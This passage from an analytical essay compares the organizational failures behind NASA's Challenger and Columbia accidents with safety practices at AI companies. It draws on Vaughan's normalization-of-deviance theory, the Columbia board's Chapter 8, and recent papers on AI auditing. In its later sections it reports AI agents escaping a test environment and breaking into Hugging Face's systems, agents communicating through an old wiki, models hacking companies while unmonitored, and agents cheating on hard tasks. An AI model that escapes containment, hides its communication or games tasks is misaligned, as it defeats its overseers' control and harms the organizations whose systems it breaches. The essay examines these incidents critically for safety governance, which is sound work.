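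Washington's influence is harder to establish than the precedents, which are easy to trace in NASA's paperwork. The Board wrote in Chapter 8 that national leaders had "set the Columbia accident in motion", but it was more cautious in Chapter 5, where it said there was "no straightforward answer" to whether tight budgets had threatened safety. A 1994 analysis had called the early cuts a "healthy tightening up", and the Board found no evidence that consolidating the contracts had by itself added technical risk. It did conclude that by 2003 the programme was "operating too close to too many margins".

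The dates weaken the strongest version of the argument. NASA was already calling foam debris "in-family" by 1993, before most of the staff cuts, so the cuts of the 1990s can't have made foam acceptable in the first place. They better explain why nobody questioned that judgment later. Vaughan could correctly reply that money had been short since the shuttle's beginnings, but a constant shortage can't explain why NASA grounded the fleet for some faults and kept flying with others.

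The comparison is also limited because both cases ended in disaster. Vaughan chose the concepts for one accident and then applied them to a second, and Chapter 8 contains no comparable study of an agency that had similar cuts but no accident. Two cases can show that an explanation is possible and fits in detail, but not how often such pressures lead to disaster.

Other scholars have disputed the explanation. Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents, complained in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's book on Challenger explained the launch decision by culture instead of power. He thought the important fact was that managers had overridden engineers who objected. In Chapter 8, the Board partly answered this objection by describing how rank silenced people and determined whose opinions counted. *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident*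 (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006) applies groupthink, in which a close-knit group suppresses its own doubts, to both accidents. Groupthink might explain why a meeting fell silent, but it is less useful for explaining decisions that different people repeated over two decades.

The Board measured NASA against "high-reliability organizations", researchers' term for bodies such as nuclear power plants that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. In *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* (2008), Arjen Boin and Paul Schulman objected to this standard, arguing that NASA's human space flight programme had never been such an organization and never could be. Their objection matters more for the Board's remedies than for its history of the cuts. If they are right, NASA would have failed to meet the standard in any year, so that failure does little to explain what went wrong between 1986 and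 2003.

### Who was responsible

After Challenger, the managers who had made the flawed decisions were transferred or retired early. After Columbia, NASA moved Ham to a lesser post. The Board warned that replacing individuals gives a false impression that the problem is solved.

Vaughan recalls that some of the Board's staff went further, believing that any other manager in Ham's position would have reacted as she did. One called her "just the person who happened to be standing there at the time". Nobody can test that belief. Managers did order an inspection when debris hit Atlantis in 1988, but that was only the second flight after Challenger, so they may have acted because the accident was recent rather than because they were better managers. If Ham's position limited what she could see, some of the responsibility shifts to those who designed the position, gave her a stake in the next launch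 and had heard O'Connor's warnings.

Congress did not welcome this reasoning. Vaughan writes that her questioners from the House science committee apparently "wanted heads to roll, but not their own". One asked her whether criminal charges were appropriate, and another grew angry when she explained that NASA's safety depended partly on what Congress was willing to pay.

### Three principles, and what NASA did

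The Board ended Chapter 8 with three principles for change.

- Leaders create an organization's culture and are responsible for changing it. In NASA's case, this meant that the White House and Congress had to provide enough money for the goals they set, and accept that the shuttle should fly only when it was ready.
- Leaders should change an organization's structure only after considering what else the change will affect. A more complex organization can fail in new ways, and it loses knowledge when people and records move.
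- An organization must make signs of danger clearer and stronger, and notice when expected information is missing. This requires safety staff with equal and independent standing.

The Board also recommended a separate technical authority, paid for by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It alone would grant waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly. This would have taken the decision about foam away from the managers who had to meet launch dates. But creating the authority meant a major reorganization, which is itself a risk under the Board's second principle. Gehman had raised this difficulty with Vaughan at the April hearing, and Chapter 8 does not entirely resolve it.

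O'Keefe promised in August 2003 that NASA would "fully comply" with the recommendations. At the retreat for senior managers in October, the official in charge said headquarters was looking into what it would mean to "legally comply" instead. The next day, leaders of the shuttle and station programmes complained that headquarters was the main obstacle to safety, and one asked which kind of compliance he should announce to his staff. They said they had trouble getting their superiors to listen to safety concerns, as engineers had before both accidents.

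In December, headquarters invited proposals for a three-year study of the agency's culture. It gave applicants three weeks, later extended by ten days, and wanted data on cultural change within six months, in time for a review of whether the shuttle could fly again. Vaughan saw the old production pressure in this schedule. She and the manager of the station programme had planned a slower study in which ethnographers would observe daily work, but he dropped it in February 2004 because he feared getting caught in agency politics if the two studies disagreed. She had also turned down NASA's request for help with its reforms, partly because she suspected it wanted her name more than her advice.

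An outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, concluded in 2005 that NASA had met twelve of the Board's fifteen conditions for flying again. NASA had not fully met the three on foam loss from the tank, the orbiter's resistance to impacts, and repairs in orbit. Seven members added a statement criticizing NASA's leaders for not holding the work to a high enough standard. NASA launched Discovery that July, and a piece of foam weighing about a pound broke off a different ramp on the tank. It missed the orbiter. New cameras recorded the foam loss, the crew inspected the heat shield in orbit, and NASA did not fly another shuttle for almost a year.

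## What the comparison is used to argue about AI companies

Some researchers now apply Diane Vaughan's account of Challenger to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The fullest attempt, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), argues that such a company could complete all its safety procedures and still drift towards disaster.

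Barkett and colleagues examine Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, but not Columbia. At Three Mile Island, operators had grown used to working around small faults. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator. The researchers chose these accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

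### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues start with production pressure. AI companies are racing one another, and governments in the United States and China treat AI as a matter of national security. Both pressures make it harder to justify a safety test that might delay a release. Barkett and colleagues say people who urge caution now have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers had to before Challenger's launch.

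The evidence for that last claim is thin. We know the burden of proof shifted at NASA because people on the call testified about it. For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues cite four works. Three are older than ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022: a theoretical model of an AI race, a book on superintelligence and a paper on the rhetoric of races. The three may explain why a company would shift the burden of proof, but they can't show that any company has done so.

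The argument about past success is stronger. Companies test their models on benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) and treat good scores as evidence of safety. If a model passes and its release goes well, people trust both the model and the tests more, and stricter tests for the next model become harder to justify. A safe shuttle flight was weak evidence that the next would be safe, and a safe release should be even weaker evidence, because each new model differs from the last. Barkett and colleagues cite an incident OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

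The main evidence for structural secrecy, the way hierarchy and division of labour keep warnings from decision-makers, is a series of resignations. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 "after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly". Jan Leike, who led its research on keeping very advanced AI under human control, resigned that May and wrote that safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Barkett and colleagues also cite a February 2026 report of departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

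Leike's resignation is poor evidence of secrecy. He was an executive, so his warnings could reach the company's leaders, and he left because he disagreed with its priorities. His case fits Charles Perrow's objection to Vaughan, that the people in charge heard the experts and overruled them.

Barkett and colleagues think the weakening of independent oversight may be the most advanced of the four mechanisms. AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. Outsiders fall further behind each year because the knowledge needed to check the companies' work comes from building the systems. The paper calls this weakening "erosion", a word that fits Boeing's regulator, which once had more independence, better than it fits AI, where strong outside oversight never existed.

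### The remedies, and what Columbia adds

Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report outside the chain of command that sets release dates, and to have the power to stop a release. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing. Before each release, staff would imagine that it had failed and work out which decisions could have caused the failure. A company would need fresh evidence of safety for each generation of models, and could widen a release only after showing that the current stage was safe. Outside evaluators would have guaranteed access and funding from sources other than the company. Barkett and colleagues also propose anonymous incident reporting, as in aviation, and more funding for research into how models work internally.

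NASA tried some of these safeguards after Challenger, but they weakened as budgets fell and memories faded. Anyone proposing a safety office for an AI company therefore needs to say who will pay for it in ten years, and who could object if managers started to shrink it.

Columbia would also have helped Barkett and colleagues answer an objection they raise themselves, which is that people in AI companies are far more aware of these dangers than people at NASA or Boeing were. Some of the companies are even prominent in public discussion of AI risk. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not prevent drift if the organization stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. NASA after 1986 is the best available evidence for it, because the agency repeated much of its earlier failure even after reading a presidential commission's report on it.

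### Audits and dissent

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from several industries, including food safety, aviation and finance. It uses Boeing as an example of the danger of letting a company certify its own work. By the time of the 737 MAX, the regulator had delegated so much that Boeing itself certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39 percent of respondents reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

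Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine whole companies as well as individual models, and to treat near-misses as early warnings. Outside testers have so far concentrated on what models can do, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no established practice for assessing an AI company's attitude to risk. Auditors would need to see material such as board minutes, internal incident reports and records of how staff escalated concerns. Who pays the auditors also matters. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm a reason to keep its client happy. NASA's safety offices similarly depended on the shuttle programme for funding.

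Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) also use this literature in *Unsafe at any AUC*, but they reject the idea that AI itself is a looming catastrophe. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's performance.) They are concerned with harms such as those from a healthcare model that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used past spending as a measure of medical need. They list six lessons that organizations have failed to learn from disasters, including lessons about permanent rush, the suppression of bad news and the belief that safe parts make a safe system. Challenger is their example of poor risk perception, because NASA lost its understanding of the temperatures at which the shuttle was safe.

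Kroll and colleagues also doubt that a company can install a safety culture the way it installs software. In experiments, appointed devil's advocates had little effect when their dissent was insincere or colleagues saw it as a formality. They think safety depends on whether an organization has agreed in advance that a certain kind of warning will be decisive. Thiokol's engineers had no such agreement, so their managers could reopen the question the night before the launch. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy was an attempt to create such an agreement.

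### A test from the shuttle cases

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot offer a smoking gun". Resignations and revised safety policies are consistent with normalization of deviance, but also with a company that is learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they suggest checking whether policy changes follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest normalization.

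The shuttle cases suggest a stricter test, which requires records of four things: a written standard, a breach of it, a decision that the breach was acceptable, and later decisions that rely on that one as a precedent. The foam losses meet all four requirements. The design required that the tank shed no dangerous debris, and NASA logged the foam loss of June 1983 as an anomaly. Staff then closed the anomaly without correcting the foam loss, and a decade later they were closing new losses as "in-family". A company could behave recklessly without meeting this test, for instance by never writing down a standard.

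### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and specified the safeguards a model would need once it crossed them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

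Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. An executive told *Time*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

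Anthropic's old commitment was a written standard, but the company has recorded no breach of it. It says the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others press on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic changed the rule before the rule forced it to stop, whereas NASA kept its design requirements and flew in spite of them, so Anthropic's change is not normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense. It is more like the decisions Chapter 8 describes by Washington and NASA's leaders, who openly relaxed safeguards because of outside pressure and had reasons that seemed good to them.

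The timing test gives a mixed answer, since uncertainty about test results is information about safety and the behaviour of rivals is not. A member of Anthropic's staff, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, instead treats the change as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned many earlier commitments. Both can be right, because the policy allowed for revision but some people relied on its commitments as if they were firmer.

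A smaller episode is closer to the shuttle pattern. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, in 2024 the company finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It judged that this and a few other lapses had posed "minimal risk", and extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. Anthropic had therefore breached a written standard, recorded the breach, found it acceptable and then loosened the standard. But three days is a small overrun, Anthropic published it voluntarily, and better tests are a sensible reason for a longer interval. The log does not show anyone later using the lapse to excuse a larger one, as NASA did with erosion and foam.

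The May 2025 revision deserves more suspicion. Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more capable models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and it activated the safeguards for such models that same month. It called the revision minor. Again there was no recorded breach, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic had to meet it.

Other entries support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Columbia's managers, by contrast, asked engineers to show a "mandatory need" for pictures. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

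### OpenAI's agents

By October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents acted in ways it had not intended, the best known being the break-in at Hugging Face. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had seen "early signs" of agents misusing the internet before then, and had reported them. In the incident in the headline, agents used an old wiki site to communicate with each other. OpenAI said it had considered this "similar to the ones we'd shared".

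That phrase is uncomfortably close to "in-family", NASA's label for familiar foam losses. But OpenAI was explaining what it had chosen to disclose, not saying that the behaviour was safe. The company had recorded behaviour it did not intend, but said that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard" for reporting it, and that it was working on one.

OpenAI has also stopped work in response to incidents. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in September the company disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. These pauses count against the comparison, but not decisively, because NASA also grounded the shuttle for some faults while flying it with others. To judge the comparison, we would need to know whether OpenAI's staff discussed the early signs before July and carried on because nothing bad had come of them.

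According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both companies later put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that gave agents access to the internet, and on tasks so hard that the agents cheated. These may well be the immediate causes. Investigators who followed the method of Chapter 8 would also ask why nobody caught the mistakes and whether schedules or staffing contributed.

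### What outsiders cannot see

Companies can run models internally that the public never uses, sometimes without the usual protections. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said its models were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that the safety tests companies publish before a release may not reflect how the companies have used the model.

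Published incidents are also a poor basis for comparing companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may misbehave more, or Anthropic may just publish more. METR notes that the public accounts often contain very little information. Companies also don't always know the full extent of an incident. Fortune (2026) reported that new data showed OpenAI's agents had been active more widely than people had believed.

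The most important missing evidence is a written record of how managers classified each problem and why, like the one NASA's launch reviews produced. The Board could read that record and interview the people involved. No AI incident has yet led to a public report based on that kind of access.

### How far the comparison holds

NASA was a single public agency that depended on Congress for money, while the leading AI companies are private competitors, none much more than a decade old. Competition gives them a reason to hurry, but it also creates checks that NASA lacked. Staff who object can move to a rival, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested the safety of each other's systems.

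Chapter 8 describes reforms that followed a disaster and slowly decayed, whereas AI companies have had no comparable disaster and wrote their safety policies in anticipation of one. Such policies might be easier to give up, because nobody has seen what happens without them. Warning signs are also harder to identify. An engineer could measure the damage to an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or just how the model works. Barkett and colleagues concede this but say it makes the danger greater, since people cannot correct what they cannot see. They may be right, but the ambiguity also makes their theory harder to refute.

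Some people fear that the first major AI failure could be too destructive, or too hard to understand, for anyone to learn from it. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They note that the recent incidents became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks, and that the public reaction was fierce. They think that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, partly to control the pace of development.

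If a company knew the right precautions and neglected them, we hardly need normalization of deviance, the theory of how danger comes to look normal, to explain what it did. But Vaughan also began with a simple explanation, that NASA's managers had knowingly broken the rules, and gave it up after reading the agency's documents.

Vaughan warned in 2006 that sociologists who move into policy risk "constructing false analogies". She asked how far they could apply their research to apparently similar problems without checking that it fitted. She was confident about extending her account from Challenger to Columbia because her work for the Board had given her access to the original data, which she thought might be a rare opportunity. Barkett and colleagues had to work from published sources, and they propose testing the theory with the same kind of material, namely revised safety policies and the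 testimony of people who have left the companies.
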